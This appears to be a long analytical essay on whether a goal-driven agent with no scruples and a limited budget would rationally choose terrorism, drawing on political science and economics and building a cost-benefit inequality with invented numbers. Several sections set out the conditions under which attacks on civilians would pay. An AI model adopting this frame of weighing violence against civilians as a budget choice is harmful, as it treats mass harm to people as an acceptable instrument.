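# Whether a capable agent with limited resources would choose terrorism as a means to its goal

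## What the question asks: terrorism, goals and a limited budget

Terrorism is deliberate violence against civilians meant to influence a wider audience, usually a government. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether groups that use it achieve their stated goals. A less studied question is whether an agent that cared only about its goal, and had limited money, time and people, would choose terrorism over other uses of those resources. The question applies to militant groups, to a single person convinced that the stakes are enormous, and to artificial agents.

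Suppose an organisation wants a government to repeal one law and has a hundred units of resources, where a unit is some mixture of money, working hours and goodwill. It could spend them on lobbying legislators, a court challenge, a strike, getting sympathetic voters to the polls, or attacking civilians until the government gives in. Any units it spends on attacks are unavailable for the other options. Some of those options may also close for good once the attacks begin, since few legislators will meet people who have just killed their constituents. The question is how the organisation should spend its resources if it has no scruples at all.

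Whether a capable agent with limited resources would choose terrorism depends on what "terrorism", "works" and "rational" mean, and people who disagree about the answer often define these words differently.

### What counts as terrorism

In *Defining Terrorism*, Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026) compared 470 definitions from scholars, governments and intergovernmental bodies. The definitions overlap more than the field's reputation suggests. Violence or force, a political objective, fear, threat and organised, purposive action appear consistently in definitions from before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lucić and colleagues attribute the lack of an agreed definition mostly to politics. Calling an act terrorism condemns it, so people who agree about what happened still dispute the label. They also dispute whether a state can commit terrorism. According to a University of Oslo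 guide, the European Union's definition covers only individuals and groups.

Civilian victims are a secondary element in that comparison, more prominent in some periods than in others. They have to be essential when the question is whether hurting civilians achieves an agent's goal, and this excludes much of what people ordinarily call terrorism. *The Balance of Terror* (Gambill, 1998) defines terrorism as an attempt to change a political actor's policies through violence, or the threat of it, against that actor's civilian constituency. This definition excludes the 1983 suicide bombing that killed 241 American servicemen at their barracks in Beirut, which Ronald Reagan called an act of terrorism, because the victims were not civilians. It also covers violence by states, such as Iraq's missile attacks on Tehran in 1988.

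The political scientist Page Fortna, who studies civil wars, uses a narrower definition: systematic, indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets, meant to influence a wider audience. The word "indiscriminate" matters because rebels in civil wars everywhere also kill selected civilians, such as suspected collaborators, to control the population. *Extremism and Terrorism* (2024), a study of rebel groups that builds on a later version of Fortna's definition, excludes those killings, partly because their logic is probably different and partly because they are so common that they hardly distinguish one group from another. The study also keeps a group's cause out of the definition. Otherwise the argument would be circular, because groups would count as extreme for using terrorism and the study would then find that extreme groups use terrorism.

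The Global Terrorism Database, built by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland and used in many statistical studies, has a much broader definition. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an incident qualifies if someone other than a state intentionally uses or threatens violence against people or property to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through intimidation or coercion. START's *Using GTD* invites researchers to filter the incidents to match their own definition. This is sensible, but it means that damage to an empty building can count as terrorism in one study and not in another, even when both use the database.

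Some groups mostly fight soldiers. The US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations doesn't separate them from groups that mostly attack civilians, and a group that only occasionally attacks civilians can be on it. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Max Abrahms (2006) took his sample from this list and separated the groups by counting their attacks. He classed a group as a guerrilla group if its attacks on military and diplomatic targets outnumbered those on civilian targets, and as a "civilian-centric" terrorist group if attacks on civilian targets predominated.

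Counting attacks is a crude way to draw the line, since a guerrilla group in this sense may still murder many civilians. But where the line falls affects whether terrorism appears to work. Hezbollah's part in driving foreign forces out of southern Lebanon is a standard example of terrorism succeeding, yet by Abrahms's count Hezbollah attacked mainly military targets. Someone who sorts groups by target will therefore credit that success to fighting soldiers rather than to terrorism.

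### What the attacker wants, and what counts as getting it

Abrahms also borrows Gambill's distinction between strategic terrorism, which aims to make a government change its policy, and redemptive terrorism, which aims to obtain something specific, such as prisoners or money. One of Gambill's examples of redemptive terrorism is the 1985 hijacking of TWA flight 847, when Hezbollah militants demanded the release of 766 Lebanese prisoners held by Israel. The prisoners and the surviving American hostages all went free. A government can meet a demand like that once, but if the demand is to give up territory or change a constitution, it has to keep complying for years, with much less assurance that the violence will not resume.

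For the organisation with a hundred units to spend, money and freed members are means to its goal. Extorting them gives it a bigger budget and may make it new enemies, but the law is still in force. So even a long record of hostage-takers getting paid would not show that terrorism can get a law repealed. Abrahms leaves redemptive campaigns, which seek money or the release of members, out of the analysis for this sort of reason, since its subject is whether terrorism compels policy change.

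The other distinction Abrahms relies on, between combat and strategic effectiveness, comes from the study of air power. Combat effectiveness is the amount of damage the attacker inflicts, and strategic effectiveness is how far the attacker achieves its political goal. A bombing campaign, for example, can destroy a city without making the enemy surrender.

Gambill describes two cases from 1988 in which the damage an attack did was a poor guide to whether it advanced the attacker's goal. Iraq's missile attacks on Tehran killed a few hundred people, and Gambill thinks they were instrumental in bringing Iran to a ceasefire. That reading is open to doubt, because Iraq was also winning back ground at the time and Iran had been at war for eight years. The clearer case is Iraq's attack that same spring on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people and hardened Kurdish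 resistance.

Publicity and recruits are intermediate results, between doing damage and achieving a goal. Abrahms accepts that terrorism often brings both. Palestinian attackers killed eleven Israeli Olympians in Munich in 1972, and the United Nations General Assembly later invited Yasser Arafat to address it. The historian Bruce Hoffman doubts that the invitation would have come without the violence. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research, concludes that the verdict depends on how success is measured, because terrorism is largely ineffective at forcing political change but very often succeeds in getting a message heard. An agent that cares only about repealing the law would value attention only for its effect on repeal, and attention could make repeal much more likely or less likely.

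Even if success means political change, someone has to decide how much change is enough. Robert Pape, whose work on suicide terrorism is the best-known argument that it works, counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes for Palestinian campaigns. Abrahms objected that the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167 percent in the same period. Abrahms proposes comparing a group's announced goals with what the government ended up doing. This assumes that groups mean what they announce. That seems fair for a strategy that depends on telling a government what it must do to make the attacks stop, though some groups contradict themselves about what they want.

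### Rational in which sense?

Writers who call terrorism rational may mean that it serves the attackers' goal, or only that the attackers thought about it. Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), called the first substantive rationality and the second procedural rationality.

Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. In Simon's example, the cheapest adequate diet can be calculated from the prices of foods and the nutrients a person needs. The answer depends only on the goal and the facts of the situation, not on the person's character, mood or history. Behaviour is procedurally rational when the person decided on it through appropriate deliberation.

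People can deliberate and still do worse than they would by following a simple rule. Simon describes an experiment in which subjects try to predict the next symbol in a random sequence of two symbols, one of which appears 70 percent of the time. Subjects who always guessed the common symbol would be right 70 percent of the time, but almost nobody does this. Instead they look for a pattern, guess the common symbol on about 70 percent of trials and the rare one on the rest, and are right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

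The leaders of a militant group can do the same thing on a larger scale. They can debate their options and still choose a campaign that takes them further from what they want. Proof that they deliberated shows only that they were procedurally rational. The organisation with the hundred units needs to know whether the attacks would serve its goal, which is a question about substantive rationality. Abrahms says explicitly that *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* is about rationality in this second sense.

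Abrahms takes Simon's substantive rationality to mean actually achieving one's goals, but Simon requires only that the behaviour be *appropriate* to achieving them under the circumstances. A gamble with a one in ten chance of success is appropriate if every alternative has a one in twenty chance, even though it will fail nine times out of ten. So a low success rate alone does not show that the choice was bad, because that depends on what else the agent could have done.

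### Compared with what?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending all hundred units on attacks gives a 5 percent chance of repeal, and that doing nothing gives 1 percent. If those are the only options, the attacks look worthwhile to an agent with no scruples. Now suppose the agent could instead spend the hundred units on a voter drive that gives a 12 percent chance of repeal. The attacks are as effective as before, but the agent would give up 7 percentage points by choosing them over the voter drive.

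For terrorism to be worth choosing, it has to beat its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same resources. In Gambill's model, political actors turn to terrorism only if they expect more from it than from either diplomacy or conventional force. Most real groups have more alternatives than these two, since they could also organise, litigate, strike, publish, or keep their resources for a better moment.

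An agent deciding whether to spend a limited budget on terrorism needs to compare it with the other options it has. Abrahms found that the groups in the sample achieved three of their forty-two objectives, and compared that record with a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions. But a few hundred militants cannot impose sanctions as a state can, so the comparison shows that terrorism is a weak form of coercion without showing that the militants had a better option. Abrahms replies that blaming the poor record on the groups' weakness concedes that they rarely compel policy change. That is true, but the agent still needs to know how weak groups do when they try something else.

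Weakness alone doesn't determine whether terrorism is an actor's best option. People often describe terrorism as the weapon of those with no other options, but the lack of a good alternative doesn't make it a good choice. In Gambill's model, a weak actor can expect little from conventional force, which makes terrorism look better by comparison. But the same weakness usually leaves the actor exposed to retaliation, which lowers the expected return from terrorism too. Groups that are hard to find or have no territory to lose are less exposed.

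### An agent with no scruples

Most people reject terrorism because killing civilians is wrong, and they would still reject it if it worked perfectly. The organisation in the example, however, is an unconstrained optimiser, meaning an idealised agent that pursues its goal efficiently, with no moral limits and no need for status, revenge or belonging.

Imagining such an agent shows how much of the case against terrorism holds without moral premises. If even this agent would usually use its resources in other ways, that conclusion should matter to someone who rejects the moral argument or thinks the stakes override it. Killing bystanders would still be unacceptable even if it took few resources.

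Excluding status, revenge and belonging also matters, because all three strongly motivate real groups. Gambill's model excludes "prestige" violence, such as the holding of Western hostages in Lebanon in the mid-1980s, which raised small factions' standing within their own community. Those factions may have got exactly what they wanted from the violence, but the optimiser does not seek status and so has no use for such violence.

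This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Some attacks served purposes other than the announced goal, so their failure to reach that goal is weaker evidence against terrorism's effectiveness than it seems. Some groups were also bad at what they did, and a more capable agent might avoid their mistakes. But it would presumably also be better at lobbying, organising and persuading, so its competence doesn't obviously make violence the better choice. No real agent knows everything, however capable it is. Simon's larger point was that people have no procedure for finding the best solution to most real-world problems, so they settle for one that seems good enough.

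### What kinds of evidence there are

Datasets covering many groups can show how often those that used terrorism reached their goals. Measuring what the terrorism contributed is harder because of selection effects. Groups that choose terrorism already differ from those that don't, perhaps by being weaker or wanting more, and those differences could explain their failures.

Studies of votes and opinion get closer to cause and effect because they compare places that suffered attacks with similar places that did not, or the same public before and after an attack. But the best-known studies come from a few countries, especially Israel, and a shift in votes does not necessarily change policy. Krause, Ozturan and Young (2024) also point out that in most surveys, researchers use the word "terrorism" without knowing what respondents take it to mean.

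Case histories can trace the steps between an attack and a government's decision. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, Hoffman concludes that Jewish militant violence was a significant factor in the British withdrawal from Palestine, alongside Britain's post-war economic troubles and pressure from the United States. One such case is enough to show that terrorism can contribute to success, but not how often it does or whether the British would have left soon anyway.

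Groups' own documents and memoirs show what their members believed and which alternatives they considered, so these sources are mainly evidence about procedural rationality. There is no track record for an agent with greater abilities or higher stakes than any documented group, so the argument has to rest on whether the reasons terrorism succeeded or failed for ordinary groups would still apply.

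## Terrorism as one use of a limited budget

The organisation that wants a law repealed has reason to choose an attack only if the attack would do more to get the law repealed than the best lawful use of the same resources. It also has to allow for the chance that it will lose everything it has left as a result of the attack. Both considerations can be written as one inequality.

### The condition for choosing violence

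Let G be the value of the goal to the agent. An attack changes the probability of reaching the goal by Δ, so on average it is worth Δ × G. Δ can be negative because it includes backlash, in which the violence shifts the public, the government or allies against the attacker's goal.

An attack also exposes the agent to arrest, a ban or a military response. Let d be the chance that any of these puts the agent out of action, and let W be the value to its goal of the resources it would otherwise have left. The average loss is d × W.

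Finally, the attack uses up c units of the budget. Economists use the term "shadow price" for what one more unit would add to the goal if the agent spent it on the best alternative, and they write it as λ. The c units would have been worth λ × c elsewhere, so the attack is the better choice only if

Δ·G − d·W > λ·c

or, dividing both sides by c,

(Δ·G − d·W) / c > λ.

The left side of the condition is how much a unit of the budget advances the goal when spent on violence, after allowing for the risk. The right side is how much the same unit advances the goal when spent elsewhere, and neither side includes a moral term.

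Adding the terms is an approximation, because an agent that has already got the law repealed has no further use for its leftover resources. The condition therefore overstates what the agent stands to lose, but the error is small as long as the probabilities are small.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation values the repeal of a law at 1,000 and has 100 units to spend. If it does nothing, the law has a 10 percent chance of repeal. Its best lawful option, such as a voter drive, adds 2 percentage points for every 10 units. Two percent of 1,000 is 20, so ten units are worth 20, and λ, the value of one unit, is 2.

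Suppose an attack would use 10 units and have a 50 percent chance of putting the organisation out of action. The remaining 90 units are worth 180 at the same rate, so the organisation would lose 90 on average. It would also give up the 20 that the 10 units would have produced in the voter drive. To break even, the attack would have to be worth 110, which means raising the chance of repeal by 11 percentage points.

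To be worth choosing, an attack that uses a tenth of the budget has to add more than 10 points. That is a lot, given that the whole budget, spent lawfully, would add 20.

Although terrorism has a reputation for being cheap, a lower price barely helps in this example, because most of the loss comes from the danger to everything else the organisation could have done. If the attack cost 1 unit instead of 10, the organisation would give up only 2 in lawful gains, but it would risk the other 99 units, worth 198, for an average loss of 99. The attack would still have to add 10.1 points.

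The example also favours the attack in two ways. First, it assumes that if the organisation survives, its remaining 90 units work as well as before. If voters and legislators now avoid it, so that those units achieve half as much, the organisation loses another 45 on average (a 50 percent chance of losing 90) and the threshold rises to 15.5 points. The condition has no separate term for this loss, so it has to be counted in Δ. Second, the example treats the attack as a single event, but a threat of further violence has value only if the attacker is still there to carry it out. If the organisation has a 50 percent chance of surviving each attack, its chance of surviving four is about 6 percent.

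Some attacks would be worse than doing nothing even if they required no resources and carried no risk. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of adding 5 points to the probability of repeal, because the government loses its nerve, and otherwise subtracts 2 points, because the public rallies behind the law. Its average effect is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2, or −1.3 points, so it makes repeal less likely. The other terms can't offset this loss. The risk term d·W can only subtract, and λ can't fall below zero, because the agent can always leave a unit unused.

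The same attack would need to succeed two times in seven (about 29 percent) to leave the chance of repeal unchanged on average. It could never reach the 11-point threshold, because its best outcome adds only 5 points.

### When the answer changes

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's situation. The cases below keep the same attack, which uses 10 units of the budget, and change one or two terms at a time.

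| Situation | Lawful gain given up | Average loss from being put out of action | Points the attack must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 90 | 11 |
| Retaliation certain (d = 1) | 20 | 180 | 20 |
| Little risk of retaliation (d = 0.05) | 20 | 9 | 2.9 |
| Nothing left to lose (W = 0) | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Lawful spending useless now, but not later (λ = 0, W = 180) | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Lawful spending useless for good (λ = 0, W = 0) | 0 | 0 | anything above 0 |

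If an agent has nothing left to lose, or nobody can find it, an attack must still do better than the voter drive, but the risk to the agent no longer counts against the attack. This lowers the threshold from eleven points to two, so the conclusion that terrorism is a poor choice is weakest here. An attack with a negative Δ still falls short of the lower threshold.

The two rows with λ at zero are easy to confuse. A rich organisation may already have hired every canvasser it can use, so another ten units would add nothing to its chances. Its λ is zero, but it has a lot to lose. An organisation under a government that has banned all opposition may also have a λ of zero, and the rest of its budget may be worthless too. People who say that a group had no alternative usually mean something like this second case. But W includes the value of waiting. If the government might fall in five years, or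 a court might reopen the question, money and people that are useless today still have value, and an attack puts that value at risk.

The size of G doesn't affect any of these rows, because λ and W measure progress towards the same goal and grow with G. If the goal were worth a million instead of a thousand, the first threshold would still be 11 points.

The condition shows which facts matter, although the numbers here are invented and real agents don't know their own Δ to within a percentage point. Someone who thinks terrorism is the best choice for some group has to believe that it brings the group closer to its goal on average, and by enough to outweigh both the lawful work the group gives up and the risk to the rest of its resources.

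### Do terrorists behave like maximisers?

The idea that people weigh up violence like any other spending decision comes from the economics of crime. William Landes (1978) applied it to hijackers in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*. In his model, a potential hijacker compares the expected utility of hijacking an aircraft (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) with that of a legal alternative. The hijacker's estimate depends on the chance of capture, the chance of prison after capture and the length of the sentence. If any of these goes up, fewer people should find hijacking worthwhile.

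Hijackings of US aircraft fell sharply after the risk of capture rose. There were 124 from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973 and ten in the next three years. The share of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15 percent in 1968 to 60 percent in 1972, and to 100 percent from 1973, when airlines began searching all passengers. Landes estimated that there would have been 68 to 78 fewer hijackings in the peak years if the chance of capture had been 80 percent instead of its average of 45 percent.

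Landes also found evidence against the explanation that hijacking was a fad that ended on its own. If the American arrest and sentencing figures had only happened to move along with a worldwide fad, they should also have predicted hijackings in other countries, but they did not. About a quarter of captured hijackers ended up in mental institutions, and that share did not rise once capture became certain, so mentally ill people were apparently deterred about as much as everyone else.

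This is good evidence that people respond to risk when they consider a spectacular crime, but it is weaker evidence about terrorism. Until 1972 most of the hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, and some of the later ones wanted ransom money. *Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) separated terrorist hijackings from the rest and found that policy interventions significantly affected only the non-terrorist ones.

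One possible explanation for that result is that the terrorists valued their goal so highly, or had so little else to live for, that a higher risk of capture did not deter them. A rise in d means little to someone whose W is near zero. The organisation can also lose a hijacker and carry on. Another possibility is that they were not weighing what they stood to lose at all. Their failure to respond to one kind of deterrent can't settle this, because a group may switch to another kind of attack. The economist Walter Enders, in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, expects that switch from groups that economise on scarce resources as firms do.

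In *Terrorism: The relevance of the rational choice model* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan split rationality into three parts: whether people respond to incentives, whether they are narrowly self-interested, and whether their beliefs are free of systematic error, which economists call rational expectations. He then compared sympathisers, active terrorists and suicide attackers. Sympathisers look fairly ordinary by the standard of self-interest, since almost all of them leave the risks to others, while suicide attackers fit that standard worst.

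An unconstrained optimiser may well sacrifice itself if that serves its goal, so narrow self-interest doesn't matter here. Beliefs matter a great deal, because a group that thinks its attacks add 12 points when they subtract 1.3 could still respond sensibly to every change in risk and cost. So evidence that terrorists respond to incentives, like evidence that they deliberate, does not show that terrorism serves their goal.

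Caplan explains such errors by arguing that people hold comforting false beliefs more readily when those beliefs do them little harm. A sympathiser who is wrong about whether bombings work loses almost nothing, while a suicide attacker who makes the same mistake loses his life. This would help explain why sympathisers are common and suicide attackers rare.

In Landes's model the hijacker faces a fixed set of risks, but a government that receives a demand also makes choices. *A Theoretical Analysis of Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, Tschirhart and Cauley, 1983) models negotiations after terrorists have seized hostages or property and issued demands. Both sides pursue objectives under constraints and uncertainty. The models represent the uncertainty with "chance constraints", which require some event to have at least a given likelihood. For instance, a group might try to get as much as it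 can while insisting on at least an 80 percent chance that its members escape. The models show how the outcome shifts as the constraints change.

These models concern hostage negotiations, where the demand is usually specific, and they don't cover how a group should split its budget between lawful and violent work. But they show that Δ depends on the government's decision, which the condition leaves implicit. The government has its own reasons to refuse, including the demands it expects to face later if it gives in. *Terrorism and game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes further work on when governments concede, including cases where the terrorists may be either hardliners or moderates.

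### Making the alternatives better

If terrorism competes with other uses of a budget, a government can discourage it by making it harder to carry out or by making the alternatives more attractive. In *How to Fight Terrorism: Alternatives to Deterrence* (2003), Bruno Frey and Simon Luechinger argued for paying more attention to the second approach. Their model assumes that terrorists divide a fixed budget between terrorism and "ordinary" activity. Deterrence raises the price of terrorism, while a "benevolence" policy, as the literature calls it, lowers the price of ordinary activity, for example by opening up political participation. Under either policy, the group must give up more ordinary activity for each act of terrorism, and Frey and Luechinger concluded that terrorism would fall.

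The conclusion that deterrence reduces terrorism is fairly safe, since people normally buy less of something when its price rises. The model doesn't imply that benevolence, which lowers the price of ordinary activity, also reduces terrorism. Suppose a group has 100 units and spends 30 on terrorism and 70 on ordinary activity, and the price of ordinary activity then falls by half. If the group more than doubles its ordinary activity and spends 80 on it, only 20 is left for terrorism. But if it less than doubles its ordinary activity and spends 50 on it, 50 is left for terrorism, so the policy has increased terrorism.

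What happens depends on two effects that pull in opposite directions. Cheaper alternatives tempt the group away from terrorism (the substitution effect), but they also leave it richer, and a richer group may buy more of everything, terrorism included (the income effect). Economists combine the two in the Slutsky equation:

ε = σ − α·η

Here ε is the percentage change in terrorism for each 1 percent change in the price of ordinary activity, σ is the substitution effect, α is the share of the budget that goes to ordinary activity, and η is how strongly terrorism rises with income. With σ at 0.2, α at 0.7 and η at 1, ε is −0.5, so a 10 percent fall in the price of ordinary activity *raises* terrorism by 5 percent. If the policy makes only one small activity cheaper, so that α is 0.05, ε is +0.15 and the same price cut lowers terrorism by 1.5 percent. A targeted policy therefore carries less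 risk of increasing terrorism, but it only works if the group treats the activity as a substitute for violence, which has to be tested empirically.

The perverse result relies on treating terrorism as something the group wants for its own sake, as a household wants food. An unconstrained optimiser wants the law repealed, and violence is only one possible input. If the voter drive becomes twice as productive, λ doubles to 4, the remaining 90 units are worth 360, and the attack has to add 22 points instead of 11. Better alternatives therefore make terrorism less attractive to such an agent, unless lawful and violent work reinforce each other. But better access to politics can't draw away a group whose goal is the destruction itself, because politics adds nothing to that goal.

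So how a group reacts to better alternatives could reveal something about what it wants. I wouldn't lean on this too heavily as a test, though — 

since outsiders rarely know a group's budget or its real aims.

The condition also shows why deterrence and better alternatives work best together. The risk of being put out of action appears as d × W, so a threat of arrest deters only agents that have something to lose. Suppose a government answers the repeal campaign with a crackdown that raises d from 0.5 to 0.8 but also closes most lawful channels, so that λ falls from 2 to 0.2. The organisation's remaining 90 units are then worth 18. An attack has to make up for 14.4 in risk and 2 in forgone lawful gains, which takes about 1.6 points instead of 11, so the crackdown makes an attack much easier to justify on the organisation's own terms, even though it also makes the attack more dangerous.

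### Why a losing agent may gamble

An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The other team may well score into the empty net, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. When only winning counts, a team that is about to lose should prefer a risky plan to a safe one, even if it makes the average score worse.

The same can happen to a political organisation. Suppose repeal needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100, and the organisation has 44. Careful lobbying would reliably add 3, for a total of 47, which is too few. A desperate act has a 10 percent chance of adding 8 votes and a 90 percent chance of losing 10. The organisation would lose 8.2 votes on average, but the chance of repeal would rise from zero to 10 percent, because 8 more votes would bring the total to 52.

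An organisation that already had 53 votes would be foolish to try this, because it would turn a certain win into a 10 percent chance of one.

A negative Δ still rules out any act, but Δ is positive here because it measures the change in the *probability* of reaching the goal, which rises even though the average number of votes falls. The other terms also favour the gamble. λ is zero because safe lobbying can't change the result, and W is zero if there will never be another vote.

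This is probably the best theoretical case for violence by an agent that cares only about its goal, but it depends on two demanding conditions. First, the act must have some real chance of producing the big swing. An attack that loses 2 votes at best and 10 at worst is very risky but useless. Second, the goal must be all-or-nothing. If the organisation would value a partial amendment, or can try again after the next election, it still has something to lose.

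Most importantly, being close to defeat makes long shots in general more attractive, including nonviolent ones, and a capable agent would consider all of them. The organisation could stake everything on a court case it will probably lose, or offer a rival party a deal that will split the organisation's own supporters. If the court case has a 15 percent chance of striking down the law, it is a better choice than the attack in the example, however desperate the organisation is.

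### War, irregular violence or withdrawal

Bueno de Mesquita (2013), in *Rebel Tactics*, gives the fullest model of a group that can fight in several ways or give up. Members of a population decide whether to join a rebellion, and the rebel leaders then choose conventional war, irregular tactics or withdrawal. "Irregular tactics" covers guerrilla attacks as well as terrorism, so the category is much broader than violence against civilians. The game lasts two periods. Leaders can withdraw only if nobody has joined, and they can't return after withdrawing.

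Write k for the rebels' capacity and m for the share of the population that joins. The two ways of fighting then pay

conventional: k·a·m
irregular: k·(b·m + t)

where a and b measure how much each tactic gains from extra fighters, and t is what the leaders can achieve alone. The model assumes that t is above zero and that a is larger than b + t. So irregular tactics work better when nobody joins, and conventional war works better when everybody does. The two are equally good when m is t/(a − b). If a is 3 and b and t are both 1, for example, the leaders fight a conventional war once half the population has joined, and use irregular tactics below that.

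The choice also depends on the economic and political opportunities people have without fighting, called the outside option in the model. When these opportunities are very poor, many people join and the leaders fight a conventional war. Nobody joins when they are very good, and even the leaders give up. In between, the population stays at home, but the leaders still want to fight because their own prospects outside the rebellion are worse than anyone else's. They can manage only irregular violence, so it should be most common where opportunities are moderate.

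Better alternatives may not always reduce terrorism. In the repeal example, the choice was between an attack and a voter drive, so a better voter drive could only make the attack less attractive. But when a group can also fight a conventional war, better opportunities elsewhere may draw away its recruits before its leaders decide to stop, and the group then shifts from war to terrorism. *Economic Shocks and Rebel Tactics*, a study of local income shocks in Colombia, found a similar pattern. Insurgents favoured irregular tactics when government forces gained from local windfalls and civilians' economic opportunities improved, and conventional tactics when they grew stronger themselves.

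In the model, weak groups may also keep fighting when quitting is worth more this period, because fighting might be worth more later. Suppose nobody has joined, fighting is worth 2 to the leaders this period, and quitting is worth 2.5 in each period. If their capacity will stay the same, they should quit now and get 5 over the two periods, since fighting first and quitting later gives them only 4.5. But suppose fighting next period is equally likely to be worth 3.8 or 0.2. The leaders would keep fighting if it is worth 3.8 and quit for 2.5 if it is worth 0.2, which averages 3.15. Adding the 2 from this period gives 5.15, so fighting now is better than quitting for 5.

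Bueno de Mesquita calls this the option value of conflict, and shows that it grows as the military situation becomes more volatile. It resembles "gambling for resurrection", in which a leader facing electoral defeat continues a bad war because only victory can keep them in office. But the rebels in this model have no voters to fool and no chance of outright victory. Continuing to fight has value for them because they gain if their luck is good and can quit later if it is bad.

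By the same reasoning, a more flexible agent has cause not to fight. The leaders keep fighting because withdrawal is permanent, so fighting is the only way to keep their organisation alive. An organisation that can go quiet, keep its members and savings, and come back when conditions improve has the same option without fighting. An attack would put that option at risk, and the d × W term represents this risk.

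In the model, government victories can also lead to more terrorism. When a rebel army suffers a serious defeat, people conclude that it is weak and stop joining, and its leaders fall back on tactics that need few fighters. Bueno de Mesquita interprets the 2010 suicide bombings in the Moscow subway as the work of a Chechen rebellion that had lost much of its support. The IRA similarly turned to guerrilla tactics and assassinations after its defeat in the Irish civil war of the 1920s. These cases illustrate the model and don't test it, but they suggest that some of the selection effects in terrorism's record could come from groups turning to it when they are already losing.

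The model also allows for the opposite sequence, in which a successful irregular campaign convinces people that the rebels are strong, brings in recruits and grows into a conventional war. Bueno de Mesquita gives the Algerian War of Independence as one example. In the budget condition this would be a large gain in Δ, though it depends on the violence impressing the population more than it repels them. The model leaves out the possibility that violence repels people, since they learn only how capable the rebels are from an attack.

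The model assumes that the rebels' gain from irregular violence, t, is above zero, whether that gain is territory, resources or concessions from the government. It includes no bargaining in which the government could refuse, although Xiaoyan Qiu has since built a model in which rebels negotiate repeatedly while choosing between guerrilla and conventional war. Whether attacks on civilians in particular produce concessions is a separate question that depends on how a government interprets the attacks.

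## Why hurting civilians rarely makes a government give way

When workers strike, the employer who loses money every day can end the strike by raising wages. Terrorism puts pressure on a government less directly, by hurting civilians who can't grant the attacker's demand. The government can grant it but suffers little of the violence itself.

Attacks on civilians can pressure a government only through frightened and grieving citizens who want the attacks to stop. Those citizens may want the government to meet the attackers' demands or to hunt the attackers down, depending partly on what they expect the attackers to do next.

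### The case that it can work

The political scientist David Lake, whose argument Abrahms summarises, started from James Fearon's model of bargaining between enemies. Fighting is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a deal that reflects what each could get by fighting. Suppose a group and a government dispute something worth 100, the group has a 10 percent chance of winning an all-out fight, and each side would lose 5 in the fighting, whoever won. The group can expect 5 from fighting (10 − 5) and the government 85 (90 − 5), so both do better with any deal that gives the group between 5 and 15. If the group's chance of winning rose to 30 percent, the range would be 25 to 35.

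Lake argued that terrorism can produce this kind of shift. A group that is too weak to get a decent deal can attack, become stronger relative to the government, and get a better deal later. The reasoning is sound, but killing civilians doesn't by itself make a group much more likely to win a war, so the extra strength has to come from something else, such as new recruits.

An attack could also help a group without making it stronger, if the government has been underestimating it. Any group can announce that it is powerful and determined, so the government has little reason to believe the announcement alone. An attack may be more convincing because it uses up resources that a weaker group couldn't spare. Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler (1993) and Per Baltzer Overgaard (1994) built models in which attacks work as signals of this kind.

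In a simple example, a government does not know whether it faces a group with large resources or one with small resources. A concession is worth 10 to either group. An attack of a certain scale uses resources worth 6 to the large group and 12 to the small one. The small group would lose by copying the attack even if it won the concession, so a government that sees such an attack can infer that it faces the large group, and may decide to settle. If the attack used resources worth only 8 to the small group, that group would copy it, and the government could not tell which group it faced.

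An attack that almost any group could afford reveals little about the group that carried it out, so if terrorism is as cheap as its reputation suggests, it is a weak signal. A convincing signal has to be expensive, which is a problem for an agent with a limited budget.

In a reply to the political scientist Peter Krause, Abrahms (2013) separates two things that attackers are supposed to demonstrate through violence in this kind of theory. Accepting losses shows their determination, and inflicting losses shows how much the government will suffer if it refuses their demands. Neither shows the government what will happen if it agrees.

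### Kydd and Walter's five strategies

In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter give the fullest account of how terrorism might serve a goal. *The effectiveness of terrorism* calls it perhaps the most coherent explanation available. Kydd and Walter treat terrorism as costly signalling to two audiences, the government and the population on the attackers' own side. They count only violence by non-state groups as terrorism. They describe five strategies: attrition, intimidation, provocation, spoiling and outbidding. Each needs different circumstances to succeed.

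Attrition is the strategy closest to ordinary coercion. The group tries to show that it can keep doing harm until the government decides that the disputed policy isn't worth it. Kydd and Walter think that states often give in when their interests are peripheral and rarely when something important is at stake. It also helps the group if the government can't retaliate freely or has little tolerance for casualties. Their examples include the British withdrawals from Cyprus, Palestine and Aden. They also cite the American withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 barracks bombing, although their own definition of terrorism requires civilian victims.

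A group that uses intimidation tries to influence the population instead. It punishes people who cooperate with the government, which shows that the government can't protect them. This requires a weak state, or territory that neither side firmly controls. In Algeria's civil war in the 1990s, massacres were especially common in villages that the rebels had once held and the army was trying to retake. Much of this violence is selective, and Fortna's definition of terrorism excludes selective violence.

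Attackers can sometimes use intimidation to get what they want without a change in the law. Kydd and Walter mention American anti-abortion activists who bombed clinics to stop people from performing or seeking abortions, even if abortion stayed legal. After the killing of a doctor in Florida in 1993, however, Congress passed a law that gave clinics more protection, so official policy moved against the activists.

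A group using a provocation strategy wants the government to overreact. If soldiers respond to an attack by brutalising the community the group claims to represent, moderate members of that community may decide that the group was right about the government. Kydd and Walter give the example of Spain, where years of repression in the Basque country turned many Basques against Madrid even when they disliked attacks by the separatist group ETA.

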